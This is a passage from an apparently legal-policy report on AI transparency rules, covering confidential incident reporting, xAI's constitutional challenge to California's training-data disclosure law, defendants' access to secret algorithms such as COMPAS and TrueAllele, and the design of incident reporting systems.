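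Confidentiality also makes the office hard to supervise. If it ignored a worrying report, only its own staff, the company and anyone else who had received a copy could notice. Critics fear capture here, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can meet its officials regularly and explain why a rule is impractical, while affected members of the public don't know there is anything to discuss.

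Industry appears to have influenced the laws themselves. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then adopted audits despite a strong technology lobby, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. The two companies backed the Illinois rule, but their support could still reflect a subtler kind of influence, since a large company can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a smaller competitor can. However, the rule also binds them and exposes them to more scrutiny.

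People also move between the two sides. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and contributed to the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, which usually deals with wildfires and badly needs people who understand AI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is and why a regulator may find it hard to hire people with no past or future in the industry, though they don't show that any of the three gave biased advice.

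Defenders of the middle view would reply that whistleblowers, the published frameworks and the ban on misleading statements all limit what a captured office could hide. Sending the same report to two recipients, as Illinois does, may help more, because an attorney general who can sue has a different job from an emergency planner, and each can notice if the other does nothing.

### What companies fear from the state

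Companies object that governments cannot keep the reported information secret. Villasenor warned that hackers would target any government database of AI secrets. The number of such databases is growing, because a developer reporting one serious incident everywhere will soon have to notify California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the AI Office in Brussels. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and the risk grows further if any of them passes the report on.

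The laws protect reports unevenly once they are shared with other government bodies. New York expressly exempts copies that its office sends to those bodies from the state's records law, but SB 53 has no matching sentence. Neither state can exempt a copy held by a federal agency from federal law, so a company would have to rely on the federal exception for confidential business information. New York's law may also contain a drafting error. In the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the exemption for assessments of internal use refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a company's lawyers could reasonably want the wording fixed before sending anything sensitive.

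The American incident reports contain so little that a leak would mostly cause embarrassment. A date and a plain description of an accident would barely help a rival build a model. The assessments of internal use are riskier to leak, because even a summary can reveal what an unreleased model can do. A European root-cause analysis could be riskier still if the fault lay in the training method.

Addressing one complaint therefore makes the other worse. If California added the cause of an incident to its four items, officials would learn much more from each report, but their files would also be more worth stealing. The Illinois audit avoids some of this conflict because the documents stay with the company and the auditor goes there to read them. New York and California have so far chosen to keep the reports short.

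## Whether a government may force a company to publish its secrets

The state laws on frontier AI let companies black out trade secrets in what they publish. California's law on training data, AB 2013, has no such exemption. Three days before it took effect in January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI. The lawsuit relies mainly on two parts of the US Constitution that any American law of this kind must satisfy. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and courts treat trade secrets as property. The First Amendment protects free speech, which includes a right not to speak.

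### Secrets as property

The Takings Clause allows the government to take property for public use if it pays "just compensation", so that one owner does not bear a cost the whole public should share. The usual example is a house in the path of a new road. A trade secret has no physical form, but its owner can exclude others from it, and publication permanently ends that power. Disclosure laws rarely set aside money to compensate owners, so a company that wins a takings claim may not have to publish at all.

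Courts recognise two kinds of taking. If the government seizes or occupies property, it has to pay, however good its reasons. If a rule leaves the owner in possession but makes the property less valuable, a court weighs the owner's loss, the character of the government's action, and the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment. Those expectations have strongly influenced the decisions in the leading trade secret cases.

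### Pesticides and cigarettes

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) was about pesticides. A company that wants to sell one in the United States has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its safety. Monsanto objected to a law that let the agency publish such data. Congress had changed the rules on secrecy twice, and the Supreme Court went through the periods one by one:

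- Until October 1972, the law promised companies no confidentiality. Monsanto had no good reason to count on secrecy, so publishing this data would not be a taking.
- From 1972 to 1978, a company could mark data as a trade secret, and the agency then had to keep it confidential. Monsanto had relied on an explicit promise, so publication would be a taking.
- After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish its data and submitted it anyway to get its products registered. It had accepted a bargain, and publication would take nothing from it.

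A toxicology report could therefore have constitutional protection if Monsanto filed it in 1977 and none if it filed the same report in 1979. The Court left the law in place and told Monsanto to seek compensation from the federal government, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

Tobacco companies won *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a challenge to a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The federal appeals court for the region blocked the law even though nobody had promised the companies secrecy. Hattingh explains that the court thought the companies could reasonably expect to keep their ingredients secret because American law had traditionally let them. The court also wanted stronger evidence of a health benefit before a state could destroy valuable secrets.

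The two rulings are in some tension. Monsanto got no protection for the years when the law did not address disclosure, whereas the tobacco companies successfully argued that a long period without disclosure rules gave them a reasonable expectation of secrecy. *Reilly* does not bind courts in California, but it gives companies there an argument that *Monsanto* alone would not.

### How today's exemptions limit later laws

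If reasonable expectations decide these cases, a legislature that protects trade secrets now can make it harder to require their disclosure later. Suppose a developer invents a safety test in 2026, while California's SB 53 lets it redact trade secrets. In 2030, after an accident, the state orders developers to publish their testing methods. The developer can argue that it paid for the test believing the law would protect its secrecy. A developer that invents a test in 2031 has a much weaker claim because it knew the rule before it spent the money.

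Hattingh therefore wants states to write a public-interest exception into their AI laws from the start, even if they seldom use it. Some older laws have one. California denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosures about storage tanks for oil and other substances when public health or the environment is at stake.

The danger is real but easy to overstate. Permission to redact a document today is not a promise of permanent secrecy like the one Monsanto received, and legislators have debated AI disclosure so publicly that few developers can claim surprise. A court that followed *Reilly* might still side with the developer. Legislators could easily include a warning in the exemption that the state may later narrow it, which would make the developer's argument much harder.

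The third period in *Monsanto* suggests that a government could also offer companies something in return for disclosure. Hattingh lists registration, protection from liability and, arguably, market access. Market access has looked doubtful since 2015, when the Supreme Court held that a farmer's ordinary freedom to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. Developers don't need a licence to release a model in California, so the state currently has little to offer them.

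### When a fact counts as speech

The classic cases on compelled speech concern belief. In 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that schools could not force children to salute the flag. The Court has since extended the protection to facts that a speaker would prefer not to mention. If courts applied this strictly to businesses, food companies could refuse to print ingredient lists, so judges use more lenient tests for some commercial speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards. Here they are from the most to the least severe:

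| Test | When it applies | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary | Hard to predict |
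| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | The law survives |

The outcome often depends on whether the disclosure is commercial speech and, if so, whether it is factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer* to apply. Some judges would restrict *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements, its original setting, but most courts apply it more widely.

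The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has switched between these tests. In 2019 it used *Zauderer* to uphold a city's rule that shops warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. It later rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. In 2024 it applied strict scrutiny to two California laws and blocked their reporting requirements. One law required social media companies to report how they dealt with content such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online services to assess the risk that children would see harmful material.

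Sokhansanj and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, see an unofficial distinction in these decisions. Judges are fairly tolerant of laws that make a company describe its product, but suspicious of laws that make it adopt the government's view of a disputed subject. A November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws seems to fit this pattern. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and on the financial risks of climate change. A company has to use judgement to estimate how a warmer climate will affect its profits, whereas it can read its fuel use off a bill.

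### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013 became law in September 2024. A developer that offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. The duty covers systems released since January 2022, and the developer must post a new summary when it substantially changes a system. Small companies must also comply. The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence.

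The summary has to address twelve topics, which fall into a few groups:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the kinds of data in them and the number of data points, for which a range will do;
- whether they contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate information about consumers;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and whether and why the developer cleaned or altered them;
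- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

The law sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably use its general law against unfair competition, and that its justice department has asked for money to enforce the disclosure duty. The law also does not specify how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and most of the lawsuit is about that question.

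### What xAI claims

xAI asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend enforcement while the case continued. Its main argument is that the law takes its property. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It gives the example of a developer that trains a model on legal texts. Every rival would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal database. If the developer has to name Justia, rivals can go and collect the same material. Justia is public, so the secret lies in knowing that it is worth using, and courts do accept that an original combination of public sources can be a trade secret.

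xAI describes the law as an outright seizure, because publication ends its right to exclude others. In case the court prefers to weigh the circumstances, it adds that it began building its models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill, and expected the law to protect its work. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, agrees that reaching back to 2022 could strengthen the takings claim. But xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the law. By the reasoning in *Monsanto*, its case is good for the data behind its first model and a good deal weaker for whatever it collected later.

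In its second claim, which is about speech, xAI asks for strict scrutiny because California dictates the content of what it must publish. It also accuses the state of favouring some viewpoints, since the law exempts security and defence systems and a legislative analysis mentioned biased data. xAI argues that the state is trying to influence models' outputs by making developers disclose their training data. Even under a milder test, it thinks the law should fail because consumers judge a model by its performance and only a competitor would know how to use a list of datasets.

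Finally, xAI calls the law too vague to obey. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and a company cannot tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". xAI posted a short summary as a precaution. It says the summary reveals no trade secrets, but fears the state will find it insufficient.

### The order of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court in central California, refused the injunction. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win the whole case.

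Bernal accepted that details about datasets could in theory be trade secrets. But xAI had offered only "generalized, abstract pleading", according to the extracts in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers. Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law* adds that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from those of its competitors. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, a further reason was that xAI can sue for compensation if the state does take a secret later.

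Having to describe a secret to protect it is awkward for a company, but courts can receive such evidence under seal. xAI's own motion cited a protective order covering training data in a case against OpenAI. xAI could probably have shown the judge one real dataset and explained what a rival would gain from learning about it.

Bernal came closer to agreeing with xAI on speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the reasoning at length. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. Someone with a medical question, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. The remark about biased data came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and the law itself does not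 prescribe what developers' models should say.

That ruled out strict scrutiny. Bernal was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he hesitated to apply *Zauderer* in a case so far removed from misleading advertising, and chose the stricter *Central Hudson* test. (He wrote that xAI had proposed *Zauderer*, which appears to be a mistake, since xAI's motion asked for strict scrutiny.) He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the summaries, but later evidence might show that they were of little use or that the state had demanded more than it needed. xAI therefore had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but it had to show that it was likely to win.

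Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now. "High-level summary" may be unclear on its own, but a list of topics follows it, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

### What the published summaries contain

OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue, and both have posted summaries. OpenAI's covers all its systems together. According to Popular AI, the company lists broad sources such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says it began collecting around 2018. xAI's summary also lists only broad categories. An illustrator cannot learn from summaries like these whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

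Sokhansanj points out that such summaries weaken xAI's takings claim. If California accepts them, a company can obey the law without disclosing anything valuable, and xAI would have to explain why its own summary must reveal more than OpenAI's.

Vague disclosures create a problem for California under *Central Hudson*, which requires the law to directly advance the state's interest in informing buyers. Hardly anyone learns anything from a sentence about "public material." If the state requires more detail, buyers learn more, but so do rivals, and the takings claim gets stronger. California therefore has to defend a level of detail that is useful to buyers and nearly useless to rivals. Some of the twelve topics meet that standard fairly well. For example, a buyer can use a plain answer on whether the data includes personal information, but a rival can do little with it. The names of the sources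 are the hardest case, because xAI most wants to hide the same information that an illustrator most wants to see.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its position there is that commercial speech means speech that proposes a transaction, as an advertisement does, and that it has no economic reason to publish these summaries. California's lawyers call the disclosures "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports, and say that xAI has still not named a trade secret it would have to publish.

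Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups in support of California, addresses the argument about motive. It argues that no tobacco seller wants to mention health risks, so a rule that protected every reluctant company would end product warnings. The group asks the court to apply *Zauderer*, as it did for mobile phones. The brief also disputes that "bias" is a political word here. Engineers also use it for technical errors, such as when a program that learned about traffic only from weekdays is wrong about Sundays. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) likewise favours less strict review for laws that make accurate information about products public.

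Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to the ingredient list on a food packet, and points out that xAI made the same comparison at the hearing when it argued about trade secrets. The comparison helps California on the speech claim, because courts have long accepted ingredient lists as factual descriptions of a product, but it helps xAI on the property claim, because the tobacco companies in *Reilly* won a case about lists of ingredients.

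The group also argues that the summaries could warn parents about models trained on datasets known to contain images of child abuse. They could do this only if developers named their datasets. A summary like OpenAI's, which gives broad categories, would not reveal the problem.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because almost any fact about a product might help somebody choose, and the law's twelve topics are open-ended. One answer might be that the state can demand only facts that the developer already has and that concern how the product performs or whom it affects, but this would still cover much of what xAI regards as secret. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does,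 and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

### What the ruling could change

The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief. If the company loses, it can return to Bernal with better evidence about its datasets. If it wins, other laws may be at risk, depending on the grounds. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could threaten nearly any disclosure law, in AI or elsewhere. A ruling on property or vagueness would threaten them less. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets, which removes most of the takings problem, and some of its requirements are more specific.

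SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a free-speech challenge because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and an assessment is partly an opinion. California could answer that these risks come from the company's own product, whereas in the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024, companies had to judge what other people had written. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, where judges could disagree with a Ninth Circuit decision.

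The case cannot settle how far a government may demand information in confidence, because AB 2013 requires only publication. Confidentiality greatly weakens a takings claim. Monsanto sued over what the EPA would do with its data after receiving it, and a secret that stays inside an agency keeps most of its value. Confidentiality is less helpful against a free-speech claim. The law on children's online safety required the state to keep companies' risk assessments confidential, but the Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny because the companies had to give opinions on harmful content. A requirement to report the date and facts of an incident should be much easier to defend than a requirement to say how dangerous a company believes its model is.

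Inspections may be the easiest requirement to defend against a claim that the government has taken a company's property. xAI relies heavily on a 2021 Supreme Court decision to support its right to exclude others. The Court held that California could not make farms admit union organisers without paying the farms, but it also said that government health and safety inspections will generally not count as takings.

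## Secret software in court decisions

Criminal defendants have been asking to see secret software for years, and someone facing prison has a stronger claim to see it than a shopper or a rival company. Under Principle 8, an automated system that helps decide a case should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. In Wisconsin, judges accepted a risk score that nobody in the courtroom could explain. In New Jersey, an appeal court ordered the state to give the defence a DNA program's code, on condition that it stayed confidential.

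### The risk score in Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before the sentencing, a corrections officer wrote a report on him that included scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders, then rates the risk of new offences from one to ten. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

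Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret and does not reveal how it weighs the answers. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check the scores. He also objected to the use of group data and gender.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims. The justices reasoned that Loomis could at least check what went into the program. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times), and he could dispute any wrong answers. This only partly answers his objection, since a defendant who can confirm the number of arrests still does not know how much it raised the score. But Loomis had a weak case for a new sentence, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the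 same without COMPAS.

The court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider them when deciding whether to keep a low-risk offender out of prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone can live safely in the community. A judge may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. This distinction seems hard to maintain, because a judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community has few alternatives to prison.

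Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring;
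- the program was meant for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not how far off it might be or in which direction. One justice wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet the majority refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. Having an expert examine the formula in confidence and report to the court would have come much closer to satisfying Principle 8.

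### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

Shortly before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that the program was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk, and more likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing mainly that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants.

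Both could be right. Suppose a program labels people as high or low risk, and in two groups of 100 people, 70 percent of those it labels high and 20 percent of those it labels low go on to reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend overall:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| Labelled high, among those who do not reoffend | 18 of 50 (36%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |
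| Labelled low, among those who do reoffend | 8 of 50 (16%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |

The program treats the two groups alike by Northpointe's measure, since people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but it is much harsher on Group A by ProPublica's measure. It cannot satisfy both measures as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes.

Neither side needed the formula for this argument, because scores and later arrests are enough to measure how often a program errs and for whom. Other questions depended on the formula. In the Loomis case, the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted as a risk factor, while the state believed the program only compared men with other men. Outsiders also could not establish which answers produced the racial gap, or whether a bug had distorted one person's score. Publishing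 the formula would have helped answer these questions, but people would still have disagreed about which measure of fairness matters more.

### The code in Corey Pickett's case

In April 2017, two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route Pickett had taken. Some DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver.

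TrueAllele models how the DNA of several people could have combined to produce a sample. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. A laboratory has no true likelihood ratio to check this result against, whereas it can check a breathalyser against a blood test.

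TrueAllele was new to New Jersey, so the trial judge had to decide whether scientists generally accepted it. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers write, to find out whether the program really followed its published method. The judge refused, and they appealed. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision and told the judge to order disclosure under a protective order. Such an order works roughly like this:

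1. The defence shows that it has a "particularized need" for the material. The judge considers whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert, how specific it is, whether the court can protect the secret, and anything unusual about the case.
2. The judge's order restricts who may see the material and excludes anyone with an interest in competing software.
3. The company supplies the code, for example on a computer that is not connected to a network.
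4. The defence's expert examines it and reports on it. Anything that would reveal the code goes to the court under seal.
5. The judge can punish anyone who breaks the order.

Most of the dispute was about the terms of access to the code. Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert read it under supervision, taking notes only with pen and paper. Any breach would carry an automatic liability of $1 million. But its co-founder, Mark Perlin, had estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. The court considered this a good reason to let the expert run and test the program. It also pointed to a model order for patent lawsuits in northern California, which has no automatic liability and lets experts print parts of the code, even though the parties are often direct competitors.

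Under a protective order, Cybergenetics keeps its trade secret but loses some control over it. It must provide bug reports and records of changes as well as the code, and defence lawyers can use whatever they find to attack its product. Each new case adds a small risk of a leak. According to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021), defence teams in two TrueAllele cases first got only a read-only iPad, then won a copy of the software they could run themselves.

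Courts sometimes lift protective orders. In 2016, a federal judge gave the defence access to the code of FST, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner, and later lifted the order that kept it secret.

### Does reading the code find mistakes?

FST is the strongest example in favour of reading the code. In several validation studies, testers had run the program on samples and checked the results. When experts examined the code, they found that it dropped some of the genetic data from the calculation without alerting the user, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city stopped using FST, but by then prosecutors had used it in thousands of cases.

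The other DNA program in the Pickett opinion, STRmix, is a weaker example. The court initially suggested that analysts found its errors after its developer had to reveal the code, but later conceded that testing had already found them. In a correction published two weeks after the ruling, STRmix (2021) said that laboratory analysts using the program had found the errors and that the effects were minor. Experts supporting Pickett had told the court that one error affected 60 criminal cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios.

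TrueAllele had been through 36 validation studies. Seven appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin wrote six of those. Eighteen courts had already refused to let defendants examine the code, but the New Jersey judges thought those courts had relied too much on Perlin's testimony and on one another's rulings.

Courts elsewhere still disagree with New Jersey. In March 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the use of TrueAllele in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*. Anderson had asked for the source code, but the National Law Review reports that the judges considered the existing independent tests sufficient. TrueAllele's developer makes a similar argument in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, adding that defence experts have reviewed the code before. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more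 than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele as reliable. But those rulings are about whether a jury may hear the evidence, and a court can admit a program without anyone having compared its code with its method.

Access to the code doesn't guarantee that a defendant will win. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Law Division, refused to exclude STRmix evidence after the defence had reviewed the code. Caneiro's lawyers had argued, probably correctly, that their review was limited and that no defendant could replicate a full independent validation. An independent laboratory that tested each version of a program for all courts could examine it much more thoroughly than one expert working on one case, and fewer people would need to see the code.

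### Whether a vendor should be able to refuse

A legal privilege lets someone withhold evidence even when it is relevant, such as what a client has told a lawyer. New Jersey has a privilege for trade secrets, which does not apply if it would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. Trade secret law is meant to protect businesses from competitors, not from defendants. Judges can already refuse requests for irrelevant material and issue protective orders limiting how the rest is used or shared, so a privilege matters mainly when the evidence is relevant, the defendant needs it, and the software vendor still wants to withhold it.

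The court in Pickett's case agreed with much of this reasoning but did not abolish the privilege. Once a company shows that something is a trade secret, the defendant has to show a need for it.

Vendors can reply that they are not on trial and that punishing a leak cannot make the code secret again. Vendors who expect to lose control of their code may invest less or stop working for the police, and some of that work helps the accused. TrueAllele did not link Pickett's co-defendant to any of the samples, and defendants elsewhere have used it to try to clear their names. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court accepted that scientists can validate a program without its code and that releasing the code would hurt the company commercially.

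The second of those points is a good argument against publication but a much weaker one against disclosure under a protective order. Software companies regularly have to disclose their code under such orders in civil lawsuits, often to a rival. It would be odd to give a defendant less access than a competitor gets. The state can also put these terms in the contract before it pays for the software, and it doesn't have to buy from a vendor that rejects them.

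### What Dun & Bradstreet owed a customer

European law also gives people a right to an explanation outside the criminal courts. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer a poor risk in an automated credit assessment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this information nor properly explained why it could not. The Austrian courts then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to do.

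The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must let a person understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, but it does not have to hand over the algorithm. A complicated formula alone would not be a good enough explanation. The court suggested telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A customer might learn, for example, that one fewer unpaid bill would have got them the contract.

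A company can't simply refuse to give an explanation that it believes would reveal a trade secret. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must give the information to a court or to the supervisory authority that enforces data protection law. The court or authority then weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides how much the person may see. It might, for instance, release the list of factors but keep their exact weights confidential. Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access when it would endanger a trade secret, but datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the European Court of Justice found that provision incompatible with EU law.

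This arrangement fits Principle 8 better than the Wisconsin warnings do, because the person affected gets an explanation and an authority with the underlying material can check whether it is true. The authority needs someone who understands credit models. Few people will go to court over a €10 contract, so the ruling will probably have most of its effect through the routine answers companies send to customers. The ruling does not apply to sentencing, because the regulation excludes the work of criminal courts and the police.

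### The stalled American rule

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert witness's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid that test by submitting a program's output without an expert. In May 2025, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707, a general rule for machine-generated evidence, to close this gap. As quoted by Bexis (2025), a legal blogger, the proposed rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same evidence from a human witness would have had to meet them.

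The public could comment until February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), while an association of trial lawyers considered it too broad. In June 2026, the committee's parent body sent the rule back for revision and further study, as the law firm Proskauer reports in *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee planned a small conference on it for the autumn.

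Even if the rule had passed, it would have done little for defendants like Loomis and Pickett. Federal evidence rules do not bind state courts, and they mostly do not apply at sentencing. The prosecution presented TrueAllele through an expert, Perlin himself, so it already had to show that the software was reliable. The proposal also does not require anyone to disclose code. A judge could use it to demand better proof of reliability, but a vendor could still try to supply that proof with its own test results.

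### When the source code explains very little

Tybear Miles, who faces murder and weapons charges in New Jersey, asked for information about the facial recognition software that investigators had used. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied the test from Pickett's case to his request in *State of New Jersey v. Tybear Miles* (2026). According to Appellate Law NJ's *The Last Days of June in the Supreme Court* (2026), the state had to identify the tools it used and disclose how it used them, but an order for the source code was premature. The justices first wanted more evidence about the software's reliability, and noted that Miles did not yet know whether he needed the secret material. It is hard for a defendant to show a specific need for material he has never seen. The information Miles did win may help him work out what else to ask for.

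It may also be more useful than the code. People wrote TrueAllele's rules, so an expert can compare each part of the program with the published method. A modern facial recognition system learns from examples. Its source code mainly describes how to train and run the model, and the patterns the model uses to match faces are in its weights. An expert could read the code, find no errors, and still not know why the system picked one man's photograph. The weights would not help much either, because there is no written method to compare them with.

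An expert needs a working copy of such a system to audit it. The expert could run it on photographs of people whose identities are known, including people who resemble the defendant, and measure how often it confuses them. If the system is a language model that summarises evidence for a judge, the expert could change one fact at a time and see when the summary changes. This is close to the explanation the Court of Justice suggested for credit decisions. It can show which facts affected the summary, though not necessarily why.

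The auditor would also need the version of the software used in the case. Upturn, a group that supported Pickett, pointed out that the TrueAllele version in his case was newer than every validation study the state had cited. AI developers replace their models far more often, so a vendor would have to keep the old weights for as long as a defendant can appeal.

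## Whether reporting duties bring incidents to light

Outsiders may not know when an AI system goes wrong inside the company that built it, whereas a defendant at least knows that the state used a program against him. Reporting laws try to solve this by requiring the company to disclose incidents without being asked. Several serious incidents at AI companies became public in 2026, but mainly through victims, outside researchers, voluntary statements and a lawsuit, and apparently never through a report that a law required.

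### Learning and blame need different rules

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examine incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail, healthcare and pesticides. They describe each reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close the danger came to causing harm, whether the law requires a report, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does next.

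The goal influences most of the other choices. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes, or it can hold companies to account for harm. Few systems try to do both, because the two goals tend to need opposite rules:

| Choice | A system for learning | A system for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Often an agency that cannot punish anyone | A regulator |
| Events covered | Near misses and known flaws as well as harm | Mainly serious harm |
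| Duty to report | Usually voluntary | Usually a legal duty |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator if the reporter is a company |
| What follows | Analysis, and warnings to the rest of the industry | Audits, fines or orders |

Engineers who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, but a system that promises never to punish anyone does little for victims. Wei and Heim therefore think that a government that wants both to learn of mistakes and to hold people accountable for them may need two systems.

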